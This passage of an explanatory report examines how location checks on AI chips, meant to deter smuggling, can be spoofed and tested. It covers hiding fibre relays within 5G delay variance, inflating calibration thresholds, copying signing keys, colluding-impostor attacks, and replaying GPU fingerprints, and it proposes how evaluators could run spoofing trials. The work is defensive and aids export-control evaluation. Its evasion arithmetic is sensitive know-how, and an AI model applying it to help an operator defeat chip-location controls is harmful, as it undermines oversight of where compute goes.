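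Waiting for a slot may not be the whole explanation. The simulation sent challenges at random times, so replies that just missed a slot should have lost about as much time as the others saved, and a relay should still have added its full delay on average. Perhaps the radio had already requested a slot for another message, such as an acknowledgement, and the relayed reply arrived in time to use it. Either way, the formula is unreliable here because it assumes that a relay lengthens the round trip by exactly the relay's own delay.

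Shorter slots also reduce the relay distance that can be hidden. With the other 5G CATS settings unchanged, that distance was 973 km with 1-millisecond slots, 499 km with 0.5-millisecond slots and 260 km with 0.25-millisecond slots. With 0.125-millisecond slots it fell to 165 km, but the chip had to be 100 metres from the base station instead of 300.

Extra distance between the verifier and the cell barely changed how long a relay could hide. Adding 1,000 km of fibre there raised the threshold to 15.95 milliseconds but widened the spread only from 2.60 to 2.62, because it delayed fast and slow replies alike. A real connection of that length would also carry other traffic, which the simulation left out.

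### The comparison with PowerCATS

PowerCATS, the power-line design, has a published formula for delay but no measured distribution of delays for honest replies, so we can't calculate how far away a relay could hide within normal variation. Rajaraman and colleagues instead compare how far the verifier can be from an honest chip and still detect an ideal attacker 3,000 km from the verifier. The attacker's signals travel at the vacuum speed of light with no other delay, so a reply takes 20 milliseconds, or 10 each way. The threshold for honest replies must therefore be below 20 milliseconds.

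For 5G CATS, half the threshold is 2.9 milliseconds when the verifier is next to the cell's core network, and it rises by 5.1 microseconds per kilometre. It reaches the 10-millisecond limit at about 1,410 km. PowerCATS's published curves start at 5.3 to 7.1 milliseconds and rise by 7.6 to 10.0 microseconds per kilometre, so they reach the limit at 291 to 619 km. Default 5G fails at any distance because its full threshold is 56.40 milliseconds, far above the equivalent limit of 20 milliseconds.

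This is weak evidence that 5G is better than power lines for this purpose. The PowerCATS formula assumes that messages never queue and that the error rate is constant, while the 5G simulation includes scheduling delays. Neither set of figures comes from a working system.

### How realistic is a spread of 2.60 milliseconds?

The simulated cell served only one chip, 300 metres from the base station with a clear line of sight, and carried no other traffic. A real cell might serve hundreds or thousands of chips. But the simulator also lacked two features of low-latency 5G that should make replies faster. One would remove the request for permission to send, which took 2.27 of the median 3.65 milliseconds in a short trace of 20 checks. Rajaraman and colleagues do not claim that a real cell would do better or worse than the simulated one.

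The simulated relay also differs from the one an operator would need, because it puts the fibre between the chip and an ordinary radio link at the approved site. The chip's radio is in its package, so the operator would first have to receive the radio's signal at the new location, which would probably add delay. Forwarding the raw radio signal to the approved site would change the base station's measurement of the distance to the device.

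Other work on 5G gives very different figures. *Overload-Robust Latency in 5G-TSN* (2026) simulates a factory with obstacles, where low-latency messages took 9 to 11 milliseconds on average and 30 to 38 at the 99th percentile, even at the lightest load. Messages occupied less than 40% of the radio capacity, so congestion did not cause the long delays. A threshold at the 99th percentile would be at least about 20 milliseconds above the average, enough for a relay to hide some 2,000 km of fibre. *Stochastic End-to-End Latency Modeling of the IoT-Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) cites measurements from real 5G radio links that are more favourable to location checks, with averages of 1 to 6 milliseconds and 99th percentiles of 2 to 10.

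*ReDrone5G* (2026) reports a field trial on a private 5G network in Trondheim, Norway, in which drone control messages had an average round trip of 67.5 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 76 milliseconds. The 8.5-millisecond gap would hide a relay of at least 850 km. These times include delays in the drone's software, so they do not measure the radio network alone.

Delay varies similarly for landmarks on the ordinary internet. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) compares 990,204 pairs of round-trip times, each pair measured to the same machine in two ways. The median difference was 2.8 milliseconds, the delay that a 280 km relay would add. In about a quarter of pairs, the difference was more than 10 milliseconds, equivalent to a relay of more than 1,000 km.

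Variation in delay inside the chip and its host can also hide a relay. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that a full attestation of a server's processor and an Nvidia H200 chip took 1.16 seconds, with a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds. If the landmark timed the whole attestation, one standard deviation would hide about 3,100 km of fibre. The timed reply therefore has to be much simpler than a full attestation.

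### Counting late replies over many checks

One late reply is little evidence of a relay, because the threshold makes one honest reply in a thousand late. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore count late replies, or misses, and flag a chip when at least 9 of its last 1,000 replies miss the threshold. An honest chip should have about one. If misses are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a given window of 1,000 checks is

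P(9 or more) = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 9 to 1,000

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k replies are late. This comes to about 1.1 in a million. A large fleet would still produce some false alarms. With one check a minute, 10,000 honest chips would go through more than 5 million separate windows a year and trigger about six. The actual rule would trigger more, because it looks at the last 1,000 replies after every check, which gives misses more chances to fall in the same window.

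Rajaraman and colleagues applied the rule to the recorded timings from their relay simulation. On the 5G CATS profile, it flagged:

- 14 of 20 chips with a 50 km relay, within 1,000 checks
- all 20 chips with a 100 km relay, after a median of 374 checks
- all 20 chips with a 300 km relay, within 9 checks, which is the fewest the rule allows.

At 50 km, an average of 9.5 replies per 1,000 were late, just above the cut-off. The chance of reaching the cut-off in one window is about 61%, close to the observed 14 in 20. On default 5G, a 1,000 km relay would cause only about 4 late replies per 1,000 and have about a 2% chance of reaching the cut-off.

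How quickly this exposes an operator depends on how often the verifier checks. Running 374 checks takes just over six hours at one a minute, or 16 days at one an hour.

The rule flagged none of the 20 honest chips, and none had more than four misses. But a sample of 20 cannot confirm a false-alarm rate of one in a million, and the thresholds came from the same timings that Rajaraman and colleagues used to test the rule.

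Disabling a chip after a single miss would be far too harsh. An honest chip that misses 0.1% of checks has a 63% chance of missing at least one in 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Rajaraman and colleagues tested PowerCATS's rule, which permanently erases the key after one failure, and it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips on the 5G CATS profile and 9 of 20 on default 5G. With their renewable leases, no honest chip stopped for longer than one check.

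The best cut-off depends on how costly each kind of mistake is. Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay (2010), in *Expected loss analysis of thresholded authentication protocols in noisy conditions*, derive one for contactless devices that give some wrong answers because of radio noise. Their arithmetic also works for late answers. Let h be the share of honest replies that are late, a the share of relayed replies that are late, H the cost of a false rejection and A the cost of a false acceptance. For n checks, the cut-off is

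n(a + h)/2 − ln(A/H) ÷ 4(a − h)

For 100 checks and a 150 km relay, a is 0.27 and h is 0.001. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the cut-off is 13.6 misses, about halfway between the expected numbers of honest and relayed misses. If a false acceptance is 1,000 times as harmful, the cut-off falls to 7.1, so the verifier should flag a chip with 8 or more misses.

For a 50 km relay, with the same costs, the formula gives a usable cut-off only after about 48,000 checks. That number is higher than necessary because Dimitrakakis and colleagues use a bound that holds for any pattern of errors and is loose when errors are rare. Still, detecting a relay does take many more checks when it barely changes the miss rate.

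### Using the shortest of many round trips

A verifier can also send several challenges and judge only the shortest round trip. That filters out much of the network noise, but not a relay's delay, which is the same every time. If qᵢ is the noise in exchange i, the shortest of n relayed round trips is

t₀ + 2d/v + min(q₁, …, qₙ)

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the relay's delay remains. The verifier can then lower the threshold without rejecting more honest chips, because an honest chip needs only one fast reply.

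In the 5G CATS figures, half of honest replies take no more than 3.92 milliseconds. If the exchanges are independent, the chance that all ten of ten exchanges take longer is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A verifier that applied a 3.92-millisecond threshold to the shortest of ten exchanges would therefore reject no more honest chips than a single check with a threshold of 5.72 milliseconds. The distance a relay could hide would fall from 260 km to about 80 km.

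| Exchanges | Threshold for the shortest | Honest chips rejected | Hidden relay distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.72 ms | 0.1% | 260 km |
| 6 | 4.22 ms | 0.04% | 110 km |
| 10 | 3.92 ms | 0.1% | 80 km |
| 20 | 3.92 ms | 0.0001% | 80 km |
| 688 | 3.21 ms | 0.1% | 10 km |

Using the shortest time from twenty exchanges would reject every 100 km relay, with a false-rejection rate of one in a million. Counting misses took a median of 374 checks to detect a relay of that length, because it uses only the few replies slower than a loose threshold. Rajaraman and colleagues did not test the shortest-time method, but it is standard in delay-based geolocation. *Internet Location Verification* gives 10 to 20 round trips per landmark as typical.

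The 10 km in the last row is too precise to rely on. An error of 0.1 milliseconds in the fastest honest time would double it, and so would a chip slightly faster than those used to set the threshold.

### When delays are not independent

Both methods work less well when slow replies come in clusters. Suppose an honest chip still averages one miss per 1,000 checks, but each disturbance on the network makes three replies in a row late. Three disturbances in one window then trigger the nine-miss rule, and the chance of a false alarm rises from one in a million to about one in 200. If each disturbance makes nine replies late, a single disturbance triggers the rule, and the chance of a false alarm is about one in ten. The verifier can reduce this problem by leaving more time between checks, but it then takes longer to detect a relay.

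Taking the shortest of many round trips doesn't remove a delay that affects them all. If the carrier moves traffic for a day to a route that takes 3 milliseconds longer, the verifier must either reject correctly located chips that day or always allow for the longer route, which could hide another 300 km of relay. *Stochastic End-to-End Latency Modeling of the IoT-Edge-Cloud Continuum* cites delays of 1.68 to 5.6 milliseconds across part of Vodafone's live 5G network in London, depending on how Vodafone routed the traffic. A threshold loose enough for every route would leave almost 4 milliseconds of slack, which could hide at least 390 km of relay.

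### Tampering with the calibration

If the operator slows every calibration reply by 1 millisecond, the threshold rises by the same amount, and a relay can be 100 km longer and still pass later checks.

A threshold at the 99.9th percentile is especially easy to distort because it depends only on the slowest few replies. On the 5G CATS profile, if the operator delayed 2 in every 1,000 calibration replies by 20 milliseconds, the threshold would rise from 5.72 to at least 23 milliseconds, and the distance a relay could hide would grow from 260 km to about 2,000 km. The median would barely change, and the slow replies would look like ordinary congestion. A threshold for the shortest of many round trips is harder to move because the operator would have to delay nearly every reply in a batch.

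If the verifier keeps updating the threshold from recently accepted replies, an operator can also raise it after installation by adding a little delay at a time. A fixed threshold prevents this but may cause false rejections when the carrier changes its network.

Calibrating only on delays measured between landmarks prevents the operator from influencing the calibration, but it leaves out the delay inside the operator's building. The verifier could estimate that delay from chips of the same model elsewhere, or an inspector could measure it by bringing a trusted device to the site.

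The verifier can limit the damage by capping the threshold, whatever the calibration gives, at the longest reply time that still rules out the forbidden area. For a landmark in Singapore that cap is 13.1 milliseconds, so the verifier would reject the inflated threshold of 23 milliseconds. Near a border the cap is too strict to use. A landmark in central Seoul would need a reply within 0.27 milliseconds, but even the fastest simulated 5G CATS reply took 3.11 milliseconds. The verifier there would have to subtract the radio network's own delay, which it could learn only from a calibration that the operator had not influenced.

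## How does the verifier know that the reply came from the right chip?

Every hidden relay distance calculated so far depends on the assumption that only one device holds the signing key. If an operator copied the key of a chip registered at Kulai onto a server there and shipped the chip to China, the server could answer the Singapore landmark itself in about 1 millisecond, with no relay delay for the verifier to detect.

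The verifier could notice two devices using the same key only if both of them answered, but the chip in China can stay silent while the server answers for it.

### How well do chips guard their keys?

O'Gara and colleagues say that these location checks will work only if owners cannot read their chips' private keys. IAPS also assumes that owners cannot read them, and leaves testing that assumption to research on chip security.

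Nvidia's chips sign such proofs as part of confidential computing, a set of features that hide a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) says Nvidia brought these features to its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, with the Hopper generation. According to *EnclaveX*, each GPU contains a permanent identity key. At startup, the GPU generates a second key for signing attestations and certifies it with the identity key. An operator who extracted the identity key could therefore certify signing keys on any number of other devices.

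Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They say such an attacker could use focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes to extract the keys. The risk is plausible, but they give no cost or success rate for doing this to an AI chip.

Whether extracting keys is worthwhile depends on the cost per chip and how often chips survive, both of which an evaluator could measure. Each chip has its own key, so an operator who wants to move 1,000 chips has to repeat the extraction 1,000 times. Any chip ruined in the process is no longer worth smuggling.

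*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting AI chips in enclosures that wipe the key after tampering and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This is still only a design, and early versions may have to compromise on security.

### Why more landmarks cannot replace the key

A verifier cannot avoid the risk of leaked keys by doing without keys and timing the replies from more directions. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that this fails even if the landmarks can coordinate in secret, send messages at the speed of light and time the replies perfectly. The honest device has no credential except its position, so several impostors working together can do everything it can.

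The proof is an explicit attack:

1. Draw a circle around the claimed position, small enough that no landmark is inside it.
2. Put an impostor wherever a straight line from a landmark to the claimed position crosses the circle.
3. Each impostor intercepts its landmark's messages and shares them with the others. It holds some copies back, so that all the impostors, itself included, have each message at the same moment.
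4. Each impostor works out what an honest device would reply and sends that to its own landmark.

In this example, one landmark is to the west and another to the east of a circle with a radius of 30 km, a distance light travels in 0.1 milliseconds. One impostor is at the circle's western edge and the other at its eastern edge. The western landmark's message passes the western impostor at time zero and would reach an honest device at the centre 0.1 milliseconds later. The eastern impostor gets a copy at 0.2 milliseconds, and the western one waits until then to reply. Both impostors therefore reply 0.1 milliseconds later than the honest device would, but each is 30 km closer to its landmark, so their replies arrive exactly when honest ones would.

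The attack takes no more computing power than an honest device has, so stronger encryption does not prevent it. Each extra landmark forces the attacker to add at most one more impostor. A smuggler with a copied key would have an even easier task, needing only one device at the approved site.

A secret that cannot leave the chip makes the fourth step impossible. The impostors cannot work out the reply without it, so they have to relay the number to the chip and wait for its answer, which adds a delay that grows with distance. Chandran and colleagues mention that the verifiers could give every device tamper-proof hardware that holds a secret and that nobody can clone, but they set this option aside because they wanted position to be the only credential. Such hardware is the natural choice for AI chips, and the theorem does not rule out location checks as long as the keys stay in the chips.

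Chandran and colleagues also found a method that needs no secret. The landmarks broadcast more random data than the impostors can store, timed so that the streams meet at the claimed position. Only a device there can combine them into the right answer in time. This would be of little use for export control, because it proves only that some device is at that position. An operator could leave a cheap receiver in the data centre and move the AI chips elsewhere.

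### From the landmark to the chip and back

Even with a safe key, the landmark's clock runs while the challenge passes through equipment that the operator controls. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the part of the path inside the host. It gives the developer's own understanding, but *EnclaveX* describes a similar exchange. A complete round trip would go roughly as follows:

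1. The challenge crosses the network to the host computer, where the operating system passes it to the program that handles location checks. If the host is busy, the program has to wait its turn.
2. The program calls Nvidia's management library, which forwards the request to the driver, the software that controls the GPU.
3. The driver asks a small control processor on the GPU for signed measurements, which are a record of the firmware and settings the GPU is running.
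4. The control processor gathers the measurements and signs them together with the random number. Other work may delay it.
5. The reply returns through the driver, the library, the program and the network.

Confidential mode can slow the third step. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), data passing between the host and the GPU goes through an encrypted holding area in memory, and these transfers are one of the mode's main sources of overhead.

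Variation in any of these steps widens the gap between the threshold T and the fastest honest time t₀. If the operator can also save a total time s by making steps faster than they were in any honest measurement, the hidden relay distance becomes

d = v × (T − t₀ + s) ÷ 2

Suppose an ordinary host takes 0.3 milliseconds to pass on a challenge, and the operator replaces it with a dedicated machine that takes 0.05. The 0.25 milliseconds saved can hide the delay from 25 km of fibre. That is trivial at Kulai, but in central Seoul, 0.4 milliseconds of slack is enough to hide a relay from North Korea, and the saving provides more than half of that.

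### How long does a signature take?

A signature could contribute far more slack than the host. Attestation of an H200 in *EnclaveX* took 1.16 seconds on average, but that time covers much more than the GPU's signature. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote party checks two proofs, one from the host's processor about the software in the virtual machine and one from the GPU. The time in *EnclaveX* runs from when the machine starts collecting this evidence until it receives the verdict. The verifier ran on the same host, so the 100 runs include no network delay. The test also skipped one signature check, because the processor was a pre-production model, and any GPU measurements that the software did not recognise.

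The figure therefore does not show how long the GPU takes to sign. *EnclaveX* also reports an average of 14.7 milliseconds for a lighter attestation of a single application, signed by software in the virtual machine. The standard deviation it gives, 150.8 milliseconds, must be a mistake, because 100 durations with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 147 milliseconds.

Signing times on other hardware also depend heavily on the design. *ExclaveFL* (2024) reports that a virtual machine needed less than 7 milliseconds to fetch a signed report from the security processor in an AMD chip. A software version of a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that stores keys and signs with them, took 4 milliseconds. In *TPM-Attest* (2026), the TPM built into an Intel desktop computer took 2.10 seconds, about 500 times as long as the software version.

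Most of these times are too long to include in a distance measurement. If the verifier subtracts nothing for a signature that takes 1.16 seconds, the distance bound is 174,000 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth. If it subtracts the usual signing time, an operator who signs slightly faster gains room for a relay:

| Operation | Average time | Relay hidden by a 1% speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Full attestation, H200 and Intel processor (*EnclaveX*) | 1,161 ms | 1,160 km |
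| Signature from an Intel desktop's TPM (*TPM-Attest*) | 2,100 ms | 2,100 km |
| Signed report from AMD's security processor (*ExclaveFL*) | under 7 ms | under 7 km |
| Signature from a software TPM (*ExclaveFL*) | 4 ms | 4 km |

A faster network would make almost no difference. The H200 attestation time has a standard deviation of 31.3 milliseconds. Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding a network with a standard deviation of 0.5 milliseconds raises the total only to 31.304 milliseconds.

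*ExclaveFL* also shows why the timed input should be short. Signing took the same time regardless of the size of the data, because the signature covers only a fixed-length summary of it. But computing that summary for 1 gigabyte of data took 687 milliseconds.

### Timing a quick exchange and signing it separately

Distance-bounding protocols avoid the problem by keeping the signature out of the timed step. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* lists what the approach of Brands and Chaum requires: messages of a single bit, a dedicated channel, and no computation beyond a simple logical operation while the clock is running. In their 1993 protocol, applied to a chip and a landmark:

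1. The chip chooses a string of secret random bits and sends the landmark a commitment, a code that fixes the string without revealing it.
2. The landmark sends one random bit and starts its clock. The chip compares it with the next secret bit and at once replies 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. The two repeat this for every bit in the string.
3. With the clock stopped, the chip reveals its secret string and signs a record of all the bits it received and sent.
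4. The landmark checks the commitment, the signature and the time of every exchange.

A server near the landmark does not have the secret bits. It could guess each reply and query the chip later, or guess the landmark's bits and query the chip beforehand. The chip signs a record of what it received and sent, so any wrong guess causes a mismatch. Each guess has a one-in-two chance of being right, so the server succeeds over n exchanges with probability (1/2)ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20. The signature can take two seconds without weakening the result.

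An internet version would need one change, a challenge and a secret in each exchange that are too long to guess, such as 128 bits. The verifier would keep only the shortest of many round trips, so with single bits an operator could relay all the exchanges but one, guess that one, and be right half the time. On a connection that carries a billion bits per second, 128 bits take about 0.13 microseconds to send, enough to hide 13 metres of relay.

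The chip can also produce the slow signature before the timed challenges. The chip and the landmark use the signature to agree on a temporary shared key, and the chip then answers each challenge with a short code computed from that key. Rajaraman and colleagues allow 10 microseconds for this code, which could hide at most 1 km of fibre relay.

The shared key also has to stay inside the GPU. According to *EnclaveX*, in Nvidia's existing scheme the GPU shares the session key with the protected part of the host's processor. A reply authenticated with that key could come from either, so it would not prove that the GPU was nearby. The landmark would need a separate key shared only with the GPU, which would probably require new firmware. The timed messages would still pass through the host and its driver.

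### A fingerprint from racing processors

Some researchers want to recognise the chip itself, so that a copied key would be useless. Tee and Happel use tiny manufacturing differences to tell apart GPUs of the same model. A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel. In their test, these processors race to add one to a shared counter, and each records the value it found. The order in which they reach the counter differs from chip to chip, and over many rounds the recorded values form a fingerprint.

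An attacker could easily record and replay a fixed fingerprint, so Tee and Happel add a seed. This number determines which threads (strands of computation) take part in each round and how long they wait before racing. Each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, and the verifier would later send one of those seeds as its challenge.

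The test covered 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with ten runs per seed and two seeds per chip, for 480 runs in all. Eight of every ten runs served as the registered record, and the other two as later checks. Matching each check to the most similar registered fingerprint identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two checks raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

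These are good results for chips of a single model, but 24 chips form only 276 pairs. A fleet of 100,000 would form about 5 billion, with many more chances for two chips to look alike. An operator with thousands of chips could also search them for the chip most easily mistaken for the right one. If the true success rate were at the lower end of that interval, a round of checks on 10,000 genuine chips would fail to recognise about 150 of them.

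Speed is a more serious obstacle. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel recognise that an operator could hide a relay's delay in the variation between runs, or make up for it by optimising the program or overclocking the chip. A fibre relay from Kulai to the nearest part of China would add about 19 milliseconds, less than 0.7% of the run, so overclocking by 1% could be enough to cover it.

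Moving the fingerprint out of the timed exchange, as distance-bounding protocols do with the signature, would not solve this. A signature can tie the chip to the exchange by covering the record of it, but the fingerprint depends only on the chip and a seed chosen before the sale. A server with a copied key could complete the timed exchange and then fetch the fingerprint from the real chip in China, with no time limit.

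Registration would also take time. Each seed is good for only one check, because the operator could replay the answer afterwards. At one check a day for five years, with eight registered runs per seed, the manufacturer would have to run each chip for almost 12 hours before selling it. With hourly checks, it would take almost 12 days. The seeds must also come from a very large set. With only a million possible seeds, the operator could record every answer in about 34 days and then move the chip.

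Tee and Happel also acknowledge that they have not established whether fingerprints survive transport, ageing, restarts and changes in temperature, or whether an operator could simulate a chip well enough to answer without it. They suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an operator who defeats the known ones could still be caught by a new one. But the manufacturer would have to run each program on every chip before selling it, so a program written later could not help identify chips already sold.

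### Memory maps and 167 landmarks

Alpay and Alpay fingerprint a GPU by measuring how long each of its small processors takes to read different regions of memory. They tested five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200 and two workstation or consumer models, the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000. The typical timing on the RTX 5090 varied by only 0.09 clock cycles during six hours of heavy use, so the pattern is very stable, at least over a few hours.

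The evidence that memory timings can distinguish one chip from another is much weaker. A classifier matched timings to the right chip with 100% accuracy, but it had only two chips to distinguish, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different numbers of processors. Alpay and Alpay defer to earlier research on the harder task of telling apart chips of the same model.

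The method can also identify the type of chip, because a V100's memory behaves as one unit, while the memory of an H200 or a B200 shows two halves. This would expose an operator who left an older model in place of a B200, but not, by itself, one who left a single B200 to answer for a hundred others.

Alpay and Alpay combined the fingerprint with timings from RIPE Atlas to check each chip's location. They placed the V100 within 270 km of its declared site using 167 landmarks, and the B200 within 44 km using the 168 landmarks that remained after they discarded the faulty one. For each chip, they also checked the timings against 11 false locations around the world, which they call decoys, and rejected all 11.

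The tightest single disc had a radius of 298 km for the V100 and 79 km for the B200, assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, these radii grow to about 450 km and 120 km.

Another run used a machine in Sofia, Bulgaria, and far fewer landmarks, only 30 of which returned usable timings. The tightest disc had a radius of 3,168 km. Alpay and Alpay report rejecting 9 of 11 decoys, but one of the 11 was Sofia itself, so they rejected 9 of 10 false locations. The timings could not rule out Reykjavik, about 3,700 km away. The results of the two runs differed because of how close the landmarks were, not because of the fingerprint.

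Rejecting a false location is also much easier than catching an operator who has secretly moved a GPU. Alpay and Alpay checked timings from an honestly operated machine against locations where it was not. They did not move a GPU and try to make it appear to be at its old site. An operator who did so could leave the host behind to answer the landmarks, because the timed replies did not require the GPU.

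Storing the fingerprint in the same certificate does not solve this problem. The memory pattern is supposed to stay the same between checks, and the test has no seed like Tee and Happel's, so an operator who recorded the pattern once could presumably supply it again without the GPU.

Alpay and Alpay limit their claim to cooperative hosts and consider attestation with a protected key stronger where it is available. They intend the test to be run by a customer who rents a GPU and wants to check on the provider. In a smuggling case, the operator may be the only user and could alter the test program or its output.

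## How would an evaluator run a spoofing test?

The decisive test is to move an AI chip and try to make the location check accept that it is still at its old site. None of the experiments by Rajaraman and colleagues, Abdou and colleagues, or Alpay and Alpay did this. An independent laboratory could go further by combining methods from research on internet location with those of ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023), the international standard for testing whether biometric systems such as fingerprint readers can detect fakes. The table separates published practice from new proposals.

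| Step | Published practice | New proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | Biometric testers state the type of attacker and the attacks | State the region, the operator's resources and the permitted false rejection rate |
| 2. Place chips at surveyed sites | Researchers test machines at registered or self-reported positions | Inspectors confirm where each chip is |
| 3. Collect honest timings | Abdou and colleagues measured for a month at different times of day | Vary the network and the chip's workload too |
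| 4. Add delay equal to relays of known length | Researchers have done this in simulations and on recorded timings | Do it on live AI chips |
| 5. Hide decoys among the honest chips | Researchers have checked honest machines against false locations | Use chips that really are elsewhere, without telling the verifier which |
| 6. Test copied identities and false landmarks | Researchers have simulated dishonest landmarks | Use real devices, with keys issued for the test |
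| 7. Repeat after updates | The biometric standard warns that small changes can invalidate results | Run a short retest near the limit of what the system can detect |

### Fixing the claim

The laboratory needs a claim specific enough that a test could show it to be false. For the data centre at Kulai, the vendor might define the permitted region as everything within 50 km. It could claim that the verifier accepts fewer than 1% of chips whose responses are relayed over 300 km or more of fibre, and rejects at most 0.1% of chips that are inside the region. The claim would assume an operator who controls the host, network and power and can lease fibre, but cannot extract keys. It would not cover chips 50 to 300 km away, although they are outside the region.

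The laboratory should also define a trial as one complete decision by the verifier, including every retry that the rules allow. Suppose a chip must pass one check a week but may try every hour. If a relayed chip has a 1% chance of passing each check and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in the week's 168 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁸, or 82%.

*ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), the Czech edition of the biometric standard, requires a report to describe the system's full configuration and how much the evaluator knew about its defences. For a location check, the evaluator should know the landmarks' positions and the acceptance threshold. An operator could probably learn both by trial and error, so withholding them from the evaluator would make the system look stronger than it is.

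### Measuring honest chips

An inspector should visit each site, record its coordinates and match each chip's serial number to the key it signs with. Otherwise the evaluator may mistake an incorrect address for a measurement error.

The honest trials must cover ordinary working conditions, including idle chips, chips busy with training, congested networks and weekends. The Czech edition warns that a vendor may define normal use too narrowly, for example by counting only perfectly clean fingers. A chip vendor could do the same by offering idle chips on a dedicated line. The threshold would then look tight in the laboratory but reject many honest customers in use.

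The evaluator should set the threshold using the first few weeks of timings, then keep it fixed and measure the error rates on later weeks. Abdou et al. and Rajaraman et al. each measured error rates on the same data they had used to set the threshold.

Both error rates must also come from the same threshold. In the 5G CATS simulation, the threshold that rejected 0.1% of honest replies let most 150 km relays through. A threshold low enough to stop them all would have rejected about 27% of honest replies. A vendor who advertised "0.1% false rejection and no false acceptance" would be combining the best result from each setting. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines a measure that prevents this, the sum of the two error rates at one fixed threshold.

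### Adding the delay of a relay

To imitate a relay without moving the chip, the evaluator can hold each message for a set time. For a 300 km fibre relay, a delay device would hold the challenge for 1.5 milliseconds and the reply for another 1.5.

Abdou and van Oorschot describe a simpler precedent, in which researchers added modelled Wi-Fi delays to timings already recorded over wired connections. They added the delays only to the timings of machines inside the permitted triangle, to make the test as hard as possible. The false acceptance rate was 2% and the false rejection rate was 4%, about double the rates for wired machines.

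The evaluator should delay live messages rather than add the delay to recorded timings, because an extra millisecond on the path doesn't always add a millisecond to the result. In default 5G, a relayed reply can often still go out in the same sending slot it would have used without the relay. The evaluator should add the delay on the chip's side of any queue or scheduler that could absorb it.

The evaluator also needs to check the delay device, because an error of 0.1 milliseconds in the round-trip time shifts the imitated relay by 10 km. With the delay set to zero, adding the device should barely change the round-trip time, and the evaluator has to include any difference in the calculation. The evaluator can also check the device against real fibre, since 50 km of fibre in each direction should add 0.5 milliseconds.

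### What added delay misses

An added-delay test only delays an honest reply, so it can understate the possible relay distance. A real operator can also save time elsewhere, for example by using a faster host or placing a forwarding server closer to the landmark than the chip used to be. If the verifier accepts at most 2 milliseconds of added delay, the test implies a fibre relay of 200 km. An operator who saves half a millisecond can extend that to 250 km, or to 375 km if the link also runs at the vacuum speed of light. The evaluator should report the accepted delay in milliseconds first, then convert it to kilometres for each link speed and time saving that the claim allows.

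Delay on a private line may also vary less than on the public route it replaces, so relayed replies could be more consistent than those in the test. Other differences favour the verifier, because forwarding equipment adds delay and a real relay may leave traces that a delay device does not, such as a changed radio distance in a 5G design.

The biometric standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 handles uncertainty about an attacker's skill by assuming the worst case. According to the standard, this guarantees a minimum detection rate for the attacks tested and reduces the number of trials. For location checks, it means running the delay trials with the fastest host and chip settings the claim allows. The laboratory should then move at least a few chips and connect them over a real leased line. If their results differ from those of the matching delay trials, the delay trials need correcting.

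### Hiding decoys among the honest chips

Alpay and Alpay used "decoy" to mean a false location that they compared with an honest machine's timings. In the proposed test, a decoy is a working chip whose operator has declared a false location for it. Some decoys answer directly, which exposes a verifier that relies on the declared address, and others answer through a relay.

Someone outside the verifier's organisation keeps the list of decoys secret until the trials end, so the verifier's staff have to treat every late reply as they would in normal operation, including deciding whether to ask for a retry or send an inspector. Whoever classifies unclear results should not see the list either.

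Blinding is hard because staff may guess which chips are the test chips if they all registered on the same day or belong to an unfamiliar customer. The laboratory could register them gradually, under ordinary customer accounts, alongside a larger number of honest chips. A regulator or senior official would have to know about the test, because a test chip might otherwise set off a real smuggling investigation.

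### Copied identities and false landmarks

For the copied-key trials, the vendor issues a test key and installs it in two devices, one at the declared site and one elsewhere. In some trials both devices answer, and the evaluator records whether the verifier detects the duplicate and how long it takes to cancel the key. In others only the device at the declared site answers, and a check based only on timing and the key should accept it every time.

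These trials measure what happens after someone has copied a key. Measuring how hard a key is to copy takes separate laboratory work on the chip. The test keys should look like ordinary ones to the verifier, but the vendor must be able to cancel them all afterwards, because someone could use a leaked production key to pass checks for a smuggled chip for years.

A false landmark can be a server with an expired or cancelled certificate, one with a valid certificate but the wrong recorded position, or one that reports times that are too short. The evaluator increases the number of false landmarks until the verifier accepts a false location, which should take two in the Kulai layout.

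### When the verifier can't decide

Some trials will end without a clear answer, and how the evaluator counts them can greatly change the result. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, when they checked the advertised locations of 2,269 servers run by seven VPN companies. The companies claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. One advertised servers in all but seven of the world's sovereign states, and North Korea was among the locations it listed.

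The researchers could not run software on the servers, and about 90% of the servers ignored pings, so they connected from a computer in Frankfurt, through each server, to landmarks at known positions. To remove the Frankfurt leg, they had the computer connect to itself through the same server, which covers that leg twice, and subtracted 49% of that time. If the connection to a landmark took 60 milliseconds and the connection back to Frankfurt took 80, about 21 milliseconds remained for the round trip between server and landmark.

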